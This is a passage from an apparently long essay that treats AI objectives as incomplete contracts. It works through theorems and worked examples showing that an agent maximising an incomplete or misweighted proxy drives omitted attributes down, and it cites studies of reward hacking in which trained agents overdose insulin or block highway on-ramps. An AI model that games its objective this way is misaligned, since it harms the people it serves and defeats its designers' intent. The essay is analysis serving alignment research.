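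Output was 16.2 percent higher with the bonus than without it, and the estimated defect rate was 72.4 percent higher. Defects were rare in both cases, at 1.2 percent of all possible mistakes without the bonus and 1.6 percent with it, and this raw difference is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. The 72.4 percent estimate compares each worker with himself on a logarithmic scale, which magnifies changes in very small rates. Output net of defects still rose. Whether the bonus was worth paying depends on what a faulty alarm costs the factory, and the study did not measure profits.

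The effect came almost entirely from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0 percent and their defect rate by 97.0 percent. Workers who already earned a piece rate (a payment for each item) produced only 3.7 percent more, and their defects did not rise significantly. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant trade-off only among the flat-wage workers. They explain this with a model in which a new bonus has less effect on workers who already have a reason to produce more. That seems plausible, but the factories had chosen the pay systems and the two groups did different jobs, so comparing the groups gives weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

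In the round without a bonus, workers received a letter that encouraged them to work hard but offered no money. Their output was about 9 percent above the baseline, and defects did not change significantly. This gives some support to the assumption behind Proposition 1 that people will do extra work without extra pay, although only the flat-wage workers responded clearly.

Other experiments found no loss of quality. *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the evidence for the standard prediction as mixed. Hong and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that people on a piece rate did better work in its experiments than people on a flat wage. Hossain and List had run a similar bonus experiment in one of the Fujian factories, with tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found no trade-off. When Chetty, Saez and Sandor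 arranged for a journal to pay its referees for prompt reports, the referees reported faster and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before. Only their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

Hong and colleagues conclude that workers' care for an unrewarded task depends on whether the principal can observe it. A worker who expects to keep his job has a reason to protect quality that his boss can see, even if his contract doesn't mention it. This explains the contrast between the two experiments in the same factory better than conscientiousness does, since the Fujian workers let quality fall when they thought nobody could trace it to them.

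The results for schools vary as well. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the outcomes it rewarded without harming the others. Holmström, by contrast, recounts an investigation in Atlanta that found cheating on a 2009 competency test in 44 of 56 schools. At universities, research is easier to count than teaching. Thiele cites the business school at the University of Rochester, which changed how it evaluated faculty in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching got significantly better, but research output declined.

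### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it fails to specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that the objective a designer gives to an AI system resembles such a contract. Like an employer drafting a contract, the designer cannot foresee every situation or write down everything she cares about. They add that contracts between people work despite the gaps because law and custom fill many of them. A builder whose contract covers only the kitchen already knows that he may not pour leftover paint on the flower beds, but an AI system has to acquire that knowledge.

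The comparison helps explain why objectives leave things out. It is less reliable for predicting what happens next, because the economic results depend on the worker's dislike of effort, which makes the bonus rate matter. If a system maximises g·a with no penalty for effort, multiplying its objective by ten or by a tenth doesn't change its choice, as with the dosing assistant. Its designers therefore cannot reduce its effort by lowering the reward. They would have to add a penalty to the objective or limit the system in some other way.

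A machine also has no obvious equivalent of the fixed wage. A contractor without a bonus still works T hours and follows the homeowner's wishes, but a pure maximiser whose objective has a weight of zero has no reason to prefer the option its principal would like to any other, including idleness and vandalism. A smaller difference is that a machine needs no compensation for an uncertain reward, which removes the risk-aversion argument for weak incentives. But Proposition 1 also holds for a risk-neutral agent, so the argument from neglected tasks remains.

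Without a cost of effort, only the available resources limit the agent. Suppose they limit |a| to R. A plain maximiser then puts all its effort into the direction of the measure and produces a value of R|f|cos φ, out of a possible R|f|. At an angle of 45 degrees, that is still 71 percent of the maximum. The loss is this small because every task in the model starts at zero, so the agent can do no worse than ignore a task. By contrast, the scheduling assistant takes over a clinic where consultations already last fifteen minutes, and it can shorten them.

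## The theorem that an incomplete proxy can drive value arbitrarily low

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns an agent that, like the scheduling assistant, can reduce one attribute to get more of another, and that keeps doing so without limit.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the principal cares about. In the clinic, the attributes might be the promptness of appointments, the accuracy of diagnoses and the length of the nurses' breaks. The principal's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so she gains when any one of them rises and the others stay the same.

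A second function, C(s), measures the resources that a state uses. It is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and the agent can bring about a state only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The agent's proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each of J attributes, where J < L. The other L − J attributes are omitted.

The agent moves the world gradually from a starting state through other feasible states. In the long run it brings the proxy to the highest level the feasible set allows, or raises it forever if there is no highest level. The model doesn't specify the route, so the results hold for any method of optimisation. The principal chooses the proxy but can't change the state herself.

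### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

If the world settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1). To prove this, suppose the proxy leaves out the accuracy of diagnoses, and accuracy is still above its lower bound in the final state. The agent could lower accuracy slightly without changing the proxy, and this would free some resources because C is strictly increasing in every attribute. Since C is continuous, the agent could use those resources to make appointments slightly more prompt. This would raise the proxy above its value in the supposed final state, so the agent would not have stopped there.

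Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. A peer reviewer of their paper pointed out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already stated informally that a system will often set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The theorem holds without the word "often" because every attribute in the model competes for the same resources.

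Another reviewer complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work", and they could fail in the clinic. Exhausted nurses work slowly, so cutting their breaks from ten minutes to nothing might lengthen waits. An assistant that minimised waiting times would then leave the nurses some break, although its objective doesn't mention breaks. In the model, a longer break would free resources up to a point, so C would not be strictly increasing. The time doctors spend explaining a treatment fits the assumption better, since nearly every minute delays the next patient.

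### An example with two attributes

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) gives a simple example. The principal's utility is x + y, where x is, say, happiness and y is beauty. The resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each additional unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

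The best state for the principal divides the resources equally. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, so x and y are both about 3.32, and her utility is about 6.64.

The agent instead lowers y as far as it can and raises x as far as the constraint then allows. If y cannot fall below 0, then 2^y is 1, which leaves 19 for 2^x. So x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, and the principal's utility is also 4.25, about a third less than she could have had. The table repeats the calculation for other lower bounds on y.

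| Lower bound of y | Final x (the proxy) | Final utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

A negative y need not be mysterious. If 0 stands for a plain city, −5 could stand for an ugly one.

When the agent moves y from 0 to −5, it gives up five units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. Giving up the next 95 units gains it only 0.002 more. The principal would have stopped the agent long before, but the agent continues because any gain in x, however small, raises the proxy, and no loss of y lowers it. Since x can never exceed 4.32, nearly all the difference between the last three rows comes from how far y can fall.

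### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which every incomplete proxy behaves like this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if maximising the proxy brings the principal's utility down to u or lower in the long run, whatever route the agent takes. Their condition is that, for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. The set contains every state that the resources allow and that is worth at least u to the principal. A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary, which continuity guarantees here, and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, if the agent changes the world far enough in any direction, it must either run out of resources or take the principal below u. The set ignores the lower bounds bᵢ.

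According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

To see why compactness leads to the loss, let S be the set of feasible states worth at least u, for some fixed level u. If S is empty, the principal is already below u. Otherwise S is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy in S. Let B be the lowest level of attribute k in S. If the lower bound of k is below B, the agent can start from the highest-proxy state, reduce k a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The proxy is now higher than anywhere in S, so the new state, like every feasible state with a proxy at least as high, must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps pushing the proxy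 toward its maximum ends up among those states.

In the happiness and beauty example, let u = 0. Among the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give the principal a utility of at least 0, the lowest y is about −4.32, so this is B. If the lower bound on y is −5, the principal must end with a utility below 0, as she does in the table.

In the proof, "arbitrarily low" refers to a series of problems in which the attributes' lower bounds keep decreasing, so no minimum for the final utility holds across all of them. In any single problem the bounds are fixed, and the principal's utility can't fall below its level when every attribute is at its lower bound. Whether a particular omission is disastrous therefore depends on how bad the omitted attribute can get.

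For the other direction, suppose that the set is not compact for some u. It then contains states in which some attribute grows or falls without limit while the principal's utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this attribute to construct an incomplete proxy that the agent can maximise while repeatedly returning her utility to u or above. The proxy is that attribute alone if it grows without limit. If it falls without limit, the proxy is an increasing function of all the other attributes.

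### An omission that does no harm

Neth gives a case of this second kind. Let the principal's utility be x + 2y, the constraint x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy y. Each unit of resources moved from x to y loses her 1 unit of utility and gains her 2. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the agent chooses x = 0 and y = 5, which gives her a utility of 10 and is what she would have chosen herself. If x can fall to −5, the agent chooses x = −5 and y = 10, which gives her 15. In this case, the principal is better off the further x is allowed to fall.

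Compactness fails because the agent can keep exchanging x for y forever without making her worse off. However, only some proxies are safe for her as a result. Suppose the same principal, with the same constraint, gave the agent x as its proxy instead of y. With y bounded at 0 she would get 5 instead of 10, and with y bounded at −100 she would get −95. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which every incomplete proxy is ruinous if lower bounds are low enough. Without compactness, a particular proxy may be harmless or just as ruinous, and the principal has to know which attribute she left out to tell which it is.

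### Which problems meet the condition

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that are sufficient for it. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility the principal gains per unit of resources spent on that attribute. By Proposition 1, the compactness condition holds if three things are true:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
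- U and C are both additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- The marginal cost ∂C/∂sᵢ of every attribute stays above some positive number η.

The reason is easiest to see if one measures each attribute by the resources it uses. As resources move from one attribute to another, the principal gains less and less from each unit, because the sensitivity of the growing attribute tends to zero. The loss from each unit never shrinks, because the sensitivity of the falling attribute stays the same or rises. Moving enough resources therefore makes the total loss exceed the total gain by any chosen amount. The third condition ensures that an attribute can't change without limit while using almost no resources.

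A fixed budget with diminishing returns meets all three conditions. Let the constraint be x + y ≤ 10 and the principal's utility be −(2^−x + 2^−y), so that each unit she loses of an attribute lowers her utility twice as much as the previous one. With five units of each, her utility is about −0.06. If the proxy includes only x, the agent lowers y as far as it can to raise x. Her utility falls to about −1 if the minimum for y is 0, and to about −1,024 if the minimum is −10.

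The example of happiness and beauty does not meet the third condition, because the marginal cost of y shrinks toward zero as y falls. Its sets are still compact, so the conditions in Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary. The reviewer who objected to strict increase also called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption". Under that assumption, for example, a prompt appointment can't be worth less when the diagnosis is wrong. Theorem 2 doesn't require additive separability.

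### The recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. The outcome is milder than the one in their theorem. The designers' utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space.

The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent sets diversity and well-being to zero and the other two to √50, or 7.07. Utility is then 14.1, just under 30 percent below the maximum. If the designers started with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, their utility was 16, so the agent has left them worse off than before.

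Allowing negative attributes wouldn't make the outcome worse. The square of −5 is 25, so under this constraint a diversity of −5 uses resources instead of freeing them, and the agent stops at zero. The model requires an increasing cost function, but this one isn't increasing below zero. The example meets only the compactness condition of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that it meets the theorem's conditions.

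One could repair the cost function by counting the square of a negative attribute as negative, so that a diversity of −5 frees 25 units of resources. If diversity and well-being can both fall to −b, the agent sets revenue and engagement to √(50 + b²), and the designers' utility is 2√(50 + b²) − 2b. This utility is 7.3 when b is 5 and 1.0 when b is 50, and it never falls below zero. The cost function is now strictly increasing, but compactness fails, because a large sacrifice of diversity still yields a nearly equal gain in revenue. For the loss to have no limit, each further unit sacrificed has to yield less and less in return, as it does for happiness and beauty.

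### Objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too strong and too weak to explain why maximising a proxy goes wrong.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. Suppose the principal's utility can never fall below −10. Then the set of feasible states worth at least −10 contains every feasible state. That set is not compact, because lowering an attribute always keeps a state feasible, so attributes can fall without limit.

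To show that this matters, Neth replaces x + y in the example of happiness and beauty with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states exactly as x + y does. The principal's favourite state is still the one with 3.32 of each attribute, and the agent still drives y to its lower bound. Theorem 2 no longer applies, even though the principal and the agent would make the same choices as before. Neth adds that philosophers have independent reasons to doubt unbounded utility, because it causes trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

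The choice of scale does affect how large the loss looks. With the new function, the principal's best state is worth 0.999. The proxy's optimum is worth 0.986 if y can fall to 0, 0.34 if it can fall to −5, and practically nothing if it can fall to −100. Her loss can never exceed 1, but at −100 it is close to that limit. If that outcome would close the clinic, she will not care much whether the scale continues below it.

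Compactness is also too weak, because it does not by itself imply harm. Suppose the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 2, a state worth 4, and y cannot fall below 0. Compactness holds, but the agent ends in a state worth 4.25, which leaves the principal slightly better off. Neth credits the lower bound on y with preventing the harm.

She may still have been better off partway through. The starting state uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources. If the agent uses the spare 12 first, it reaches x = 4 and y = 2, which is worth 6, and only then begins to cut y. It then loses most of the gain before it stops. Comparing only the start with the end, as Neth does here, misses this kind of overoptimisation.

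### Two conditions in place of compactness

Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every feasible state that is best for the principal, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the agent ends with every omitted attribute at its lower bound, so it can't end in a state that is best for the principal. The conclusion is modest, but it requires neither compactness nor unbounded utility.

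Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness implies the other. The bounded version of happiness and beauty satisfies Minimal Balance but not compactness. For the reverse case, Neth takes a utility of x + 2y and a constraint of 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, with both attributes at least 0 and x omitted from the proxy. Compactness holds, but raising x requires giving up so much y that the principal herself would choose x = 0 and y ≈ 3.58. An agent that maximises y brings about the same state.

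In support of Minimal Balance, Neth suggests thinking of the attributes as parties bargaining over fixed resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and a fair bargain would rarely give the absent parties nothing. This is more an analogy than an argument, but the condition seems easy to satisfy. For example, a doctor planning her ideal clinic would hardly choose the lowest possible accuracy, the lowest possible understanding and no breaks.

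The second condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse for the principal than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that the agent eventually leaves the principal worse off than if it had done nothing. In the happiness and beauty example with a lower bound of 0, no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for a start at x = 3 and y = 3, which is worth 6, and fails for the start at x = 2 and y = 2. If y can fall to −5, it holds for both.

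Once Theorem 1 is in place, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It is useful because it replaces a question about sets stretching to infinity with one that a principal can try to answer. The doctor can ask whether the best imaginable clinic with zero-minute consultations would be worse than her current one, and it clearly would. The best imaginable clinic without nurses' breaks might also be worse, but that would need an argument.

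Neth defends the condition by arguing that the present state of things is usually somewhat balanced and that there is some reason for how things are. This is plausible for an established clinic but less so for a badly run one, where even a crude proxy may improve on the status quo.

His conditions also require less precision about utility. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant preserves compactness, but other changes of scale can destroy it. Actual Balance still holds after any change of scale that preserves the order of the states, so a principal who can only rank clinics can still use it. Minimal Balance still holds after any change that keeps the best states best.

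### Two measures of the loss

Neither kind of balance says how much the principal loses. For that, Neth defines two quantities, writing s* for the state that maximises the proxy and s₀ for the start:

- Ideal proxy loss is max U(s) − U(s*), the difference between the best feasible state and the one the agent brings about.
- Actual proxy loss is U(s₀) − U(s*), the difference between the start and the state the agent brings about.

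Minimal Balance makes the first loss positive, and Actual Balance makes the second positive. The first loss is never smaller than the second, since the starting state can't be better than the best one. The losses for happiness and beauty are as follows.

| Start (x, y) | Lower bound of y | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
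| (3, 3) | −5 | 7.32 | 6.68 |
| (2, 2) | −5 | 7.32 | 4.68 |

The two measures are useful for different decisions. Suppose that working out the principal's full utility function and having the agent maximise it would lower her utility by c. She should do this whenever c is below the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.40 with y bounded at 0 and 7.32 with y bounded at −5. If she can't do this, she can use the actual proxy loss to decide whether to use the agent at all. In the second row she should use it, though she gains only 0.25.

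Both measures assume that the proxy has a single best state. When there are several, Neth suggests using the one that is worst for the principal. Unlike the two balance conditions, the measures also require a utility scale on which differences are meaningful.

### Wrong weights instead of omissions

Including every attribute in the proxy does not guarantee a good outcome, because the proxy can still weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this case, assuming that the feasible attributes stay within finite limits. An agent with such a proxy always ends on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind sends the agent there, so if the frontier includes a point that is terrible for the principal, a proxy that includes everything she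 cares about can still lead to it.

In the happiness and beauty example, suppose the proxy is wx + y, where the correct value of w is 1. Unless the lower bound prevents it, the agent sets 2^x to w times 2^y, and the principal's utility is log₂(400w/(1 + w)²). A weight of 2 lowers her utility only slightly, from 6.64 to 6.47, and a weight of 10 lowers it to 5.05. If y can't fall below 0, a weight of 19 or more makes the agent set y to 0, as it would if the proxy left y out, and her utility is 4.25.

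A wrong weight and an omission have different effects when the lower bound on y falls. With a weight of 10, the agent stops at y = 0.86 because any further gain in x would require a loss of y that outweighs it even under the wrong weight. The agent would stop there whether the lower bound were −5 or −100. If the proxy omits y, the agent lowers y all the way to the bound. So in this example the loss is capped even when the weight is badly wrong, provided that the principal has some idea how wrong it could be, since an extreme enough weight has nearly the same effect as an omission.

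Cross and colleagues prove a more worrying result, that an agent can pass a test of how often its utility agrees with the principal's and still rank her worst state above all others. The result assumes that both utilities are continuous functions between 0 and 1, and it holds however small the share of states in which the two may differ noticeably. The agent's utility function follows the principal's almost everywhere but has a thin spike at her worst state. The proof shows that such an agent is possible but doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as not particularly natural. Still, a high rate of agreement proves little about an agent that searches for the single highest point.

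### Catastrophe on a bounded scale

If utility has a floor, it cannot fall arbitrarily low, so disaster needs another definition. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes a true reward that always lies between −1 and 1, and defines catastrophe by comparison with two agents. The first follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the principal's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing nothing useful but no harm. The second agent knows the world thoroughly and maximises an objective unrelated to what the principal wants, so it may rearrange everything. A result is catastrophic if its true reward is below a threshold set between the rewards of these two agents.

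By this definition, the danger comes from the agent's competence, as in the 2020 model, where an agent that could not shift resources would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues argue that, under their conditions, keeping a sufficiently capable agent safe with a fixed objective about outcomes would require an impractical amount of information about the principal's preferences. They measure this information in bits, so a proxy's quality no longer depends on how many attributes it contains. Their conditions describe environments in which almost every outcome a capable agent might aim for is far worse than the present one. This is more plausible for an agent with power over an energy grid, one of their examples, than for one that only books appointments. They also observe that most known cases of a system exploiting a flaw in its objective were benign, and that it remained unclear whether the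 dangerous scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, were easy to avoid.

### The long run and what the agent knows

Theorems 1 and 2 describe where the agent ends up if it optimises forever. They don't include a rate, so a clinic couldn't use them to predict whether the harm will take a week or a century. Neth notes that maximising a proxy may well improve things in the short run, and that predicting when the improvement ends would require further assumptions about how the agent moves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this early phase to show that a principal who keeps revising the proxy can avoid the loss.

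The theorems also assume that the agent can reach every feasible state and that nothing else changes the world. One of the peer reviewers rejected Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's set-up for this reason, since AI systems at the time had specific, limited tasks. That was truer in 2020 than it is now, but an agent can still drive down only what its actions affect. For example, an assistant that controls the appointment book can shorten consultations to nothing, but it can't reduce what the doctors know.

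The model also has no uncertainty. Neth shows how to add it by treating each number in the list as the expected level of an attribute. The same proofs still work, but the principal's utility can then depend only on those expected levels. This rules out a doctor who minds errors much more when they all fall on the same patient than when they are spread over many.

In the delegation model, the agent was worth employing because it saw the state and the principal did not. In the 2020 model, the agent has no private information, and the principal cannot act without the agent. The theorems therefore compare the outcome the agent produces with the starting state or the best possible state, not with what the principal would have achieved by deciding on her own with less knowledge.

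## When leaving out an attribute amounts to a shift, and when it does not

An assistant that leaves out one of the attributes the doctor cares about may behave exactly like an assistant with a constant bias, or it may give every patient the largest dose it can. A small model of dosing shows that the outcome depends on which attribute is left out. The model, the rule derived from it and the numbers calculated from both are new here and do not come from published work, but they require only elementary algebra.

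### One doctor and three assistants

Let a be the dose and θ the patient's need, both in milligrams. The doctor cares about pain relief, side effects and the price of the drug. Relief is worth θa to her, so each milligram does more good for a patient in greater need. Side effects cost a²/2, so each milligram does more harm than the one before. The price costs ka. Her utility is

θa − a²/2 − ka.

At dose a, one more milligram adds θ in relief and takes away a in side effects and k in money. She stops where these balance, so her ideal dose is θ − k. If a patient's need θ is below k, even the first milligram costs more than its relief is worth, and she prescribes nothing.

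Suppose the assistant's proxy leaves out the price. The assistant then maximises θa − a²/2 and gives θ. For every patient whose need is above k, this is k more than the doctor wants. If k is 5, the assistant gives 45 milligrams where she would give 40, and 75 where she would give 70, just as the original dosing assistant did.

Leaving out the price is exactly equivalent here to shifting the assistant's ideal dose. Apart from terms that the dose can't change, the doctor's utility is −½(a − (θ − k))² and the assistant's is −½(a − θ)². These are half the losses in the delegation model with a bias of k, and the halving changes nobody's choice. If the doctor's ideal doses are spread evenly, as in the delegation model, that model's results on caps and advice apply without change. Someone who saw only the doses couldn't tell whether the assistant's makers had forgotten the price or had deliberately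 set its target five milligrams too high.

Now suppose the proxy is misweighted rather than incomplete, so the assistant counts every attribute but puts a weight w less than 1 on side effects. It gives a dose of (θ − k)/w, or θ/w if the drug is free, so the gap grows with the patient's need.

An assistant that leaves out side effects altogether never chooses an intermediate dose. If it also leaves out the price, it maximises θa and gives everyone the largest dose allowed. If it counts the price, it gives the largest dose to every patient whose need is above k and nothing to the rest.

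The table shows the doses when k is 5 and the largest dose allowed is 200 milligrams.

| Need θ | Doctor | Price left out | Side effects at weight 0.8 | Side effects left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 200 |
| 85 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 200 |

For the patient in the top row, an assistant that ignores the price and one that underweights side effects give the same dose, so the doctor needs a second patient to tell them apart. She could find out whether an assistant has a stopping point by raising the limit to 500 milligrams in a simulation, which would change only the doses in the last column.

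### The general rule

Suppose the part of the principal's utility that the proxy measures is −½(a − m)², where the peak m can depend on the facts. This part has a curvature of 1, meaning that its slope falls by one for each unit of a. The agent chooses m. Let V(a) be the value to the principal of the omitted attribute, and V′(a) its marginal value, the amount that one more unit of a adds to it. At the principal's best action a*, the slope of her whole utility is zero, so −(a* − m) + V′(a*) = 0, or

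m − a* = −V′(a*).

The agent's overshoot therefore equals the negative of the omitted attribute's marginal value at the principal's best action. Leaving out the price produces a constant bias because every milligram costs the same amount, k. Leaving out any other attribute produces a constant bias only if that attribute's marginal value at her best action is the same in every case.

The attribute's total importance is irrelevant. If every treatment also carried a fixed fee of 1,000, an assistant that ignored the fee would still choose the right dose for anyone who ought to be treated. Drowsiness would act like a price per milligram if each milligram caused the same amount of it and all patients minded it equally. But if the harm from the drowsiness each milligram causes is 5 for most patients and 20 for those who drive to work, an assistant that ignores drowsiness chooses a dose 20 milligrams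 too high for the drivers.

Leaving out an attribute can also have no effect in ordinary cases. Suppose the drug is free, but a dose a above 80 milligrams damages the liver, which lowers the patient's utility by 9(a − 80)²/2. An assistant that ignores this damage still gives exactly the right dose to everyone who needs 80 milligrams or less. For a patient who needs 100, the doctor would give 82 and the assistant gives 100. Her loss is 1,620, compared with 12.5 for each patient when the assistant ignores a price of 5 per milligram. The larger dosing error, 18 milligrams rather than 5, explains only part of the difference. Liver damage also makes her utility fall ten times as steeply on either side of her ideal dose, whereas a price per milligram doesn't change the shape of the utility curve.

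If the measured part has curvature c instead of 1, the overshoot is −V′(a*)/c. The flatter the measured part, the further the agent overshoots, and if c is zero the agent may never stop. A fixed price k therefore does not guarantee a fixed bias, because the bias k/c varies when c differs between patients.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with an objective of this kind to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measured only the risk to the patient's health. Pan and colleagues took the true goal to be that of a patient with little money, who wants the lowest expected cost, including hospital visits. Larger neural networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones but used more insulin. At 32 cents a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall.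 The error is in the direction the rule predicts, but it need not be constant, because a unit of insulin does more good at some glucose levels than at others.

### An omission that looks like a small bias

An observer can also mistake a ruinous omission for a mild bias. If the 20 units of resources in the happiness and beauty example are replaced with R, the constraint becomes 2^x + 2^y ≤ R, and the principal wants x and y both equal to log₂R − 1. The agent, whose proxy is x alone, drives y to its lower bound, which the table assumes is 0, and raises x to just under log₂R. Its x is less than 1 above the ideal, however large R is.

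| Resources R | Ideal x | Agent's x | Excess of x | Shortfall of y | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.32 | 4.25 | 0.93 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 5.64 | 6.63 | 0.99 | 5.64 | 4.66 |
| 1,000 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.00 | 8.97 | 7.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.93 | 19.93 | 1.00 | 18.93 | 17.93 |

The loss keeps growing with R, even though beauty can never fall below 0. Someone who watched only x would miss this growth, because in lean and rich years alike she would see the agent follow the ideal closely and overshoot by about one unit. She would infer a constant bias of 1, which under the delegation model implies a loss of about 1 every year.

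The lower y can fall, the greater the harm and the steadier the bias. With 20 units of resources, the excess of x is 0.26 if y can fall only to 3, and 0.93 if it can fall to 0. If y can fall to −100, the excess is 1.00 for every R in the table, and the loss is above 100.

The agent appears to respond to the facts only because the same resources limit both its x and the principal's ideal. An agent with a shifted ideal point would stop one unit above the ideal even if it had the resources to go further, whereas this one stops because its resources have run out.

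The omission is hard to notice by watching happiness (x) because each unit of x takes twice as many resources as the last, so even a huge sacrifice of beauty (y) adds little happiness. But under a fixed limit such as x + y ≤ 10, cutting y by ten units allows ten more units of x, which anyone watching x would notice.

In tasks with many steps, small errors can also add up to a large one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same diabetes simulator with the goals reversed, so that the true goal was the patient's health and the proxy emphasized saving money on insulin. They describe an agent that, at any moment, was only a little more likely than a reference agent to give slightly less insulin. Yet its patient's glucose levels were typically far outside the healthy range. A doctor who compared single doses would have found only a slight bias, because the harm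 built up as the patient's condition drifted over many doses.

### Other ways for a proxy to be wrong

Besides incomplete and misweighted proxies, Neth describes correlated proxies, which may contain none of the attributes the principal cares about. A clinic might count thank-you cards as a measure of how well patients understand their treatment, because patients who understand it tend to send them. Neth notes that the first theorem about omitted attributes still applies, since its proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures. If cards and understanding compete for the staff's time, an agent that maximises cards drives understanding to its lower bound, and the correlation that justified using the proxy disappears.

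Laidlaw and colleagues make this idea precise. They call a proxy correlated if it tends to rise and fall with the true goal in the situations that some base policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the base policy imitates ordinary human driving. Under that policy, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while everyone on the ramps is stuck. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if maximising it can leave the principal worse off than the base policy would.

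Their definition depends on how well a proxy correlates with the true goal under the base policy, not on which attributes it includes, so a proxy that meets it can also be one of the other kinds. In their pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions and still correlates with the true goal under the base policy. The definition also lets the proxy and the true goal differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

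A proxy can also include an attribute that the true objective lacks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward learned from people's preferences as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that raters happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. In its example, training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

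In the dosing model, adding an attribute can produce a constant bias, just as omitting one can. If the drug's manufacturer paid the clinic a commission of 5 per milligram, and the assistant counted it but the doctor did not, every patient would get 5 milligrams too much.

Some experiments support the idea that only omissions do severe damage. If that were true, a principal could protect herself by making her list complete. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and tested whether larger networks did worse by the true goal. Larger networks did worse with one of the four misweighted proxies and with four of the other five, which left something out, replaced one measure with another or covered only part of the area. But nine cases chosen by hand prove little, and one misweighted proxy that looked harmless in this test did damage when the agent trained for longer.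 That proxy gave too little weight to smooth flight in a game about flying a plane.

The theory is less encouraging, because a wrong weighting can send an agent to any point on the Pareto frontier. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a restaurant agent whose objective includes customers' satisfaction still gives it up completely to serve more meals. Such an agent can reach the worst state for its principal only if the feasible set contains a state from which every move raises one attribute and lowers another. Cross and colleagues consider such sets possible but not very natural. In the clinic, for example, a state with inaccurate diagnoses, long waits and no breaks would not qualify, because the staff could improve all three at once.

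### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

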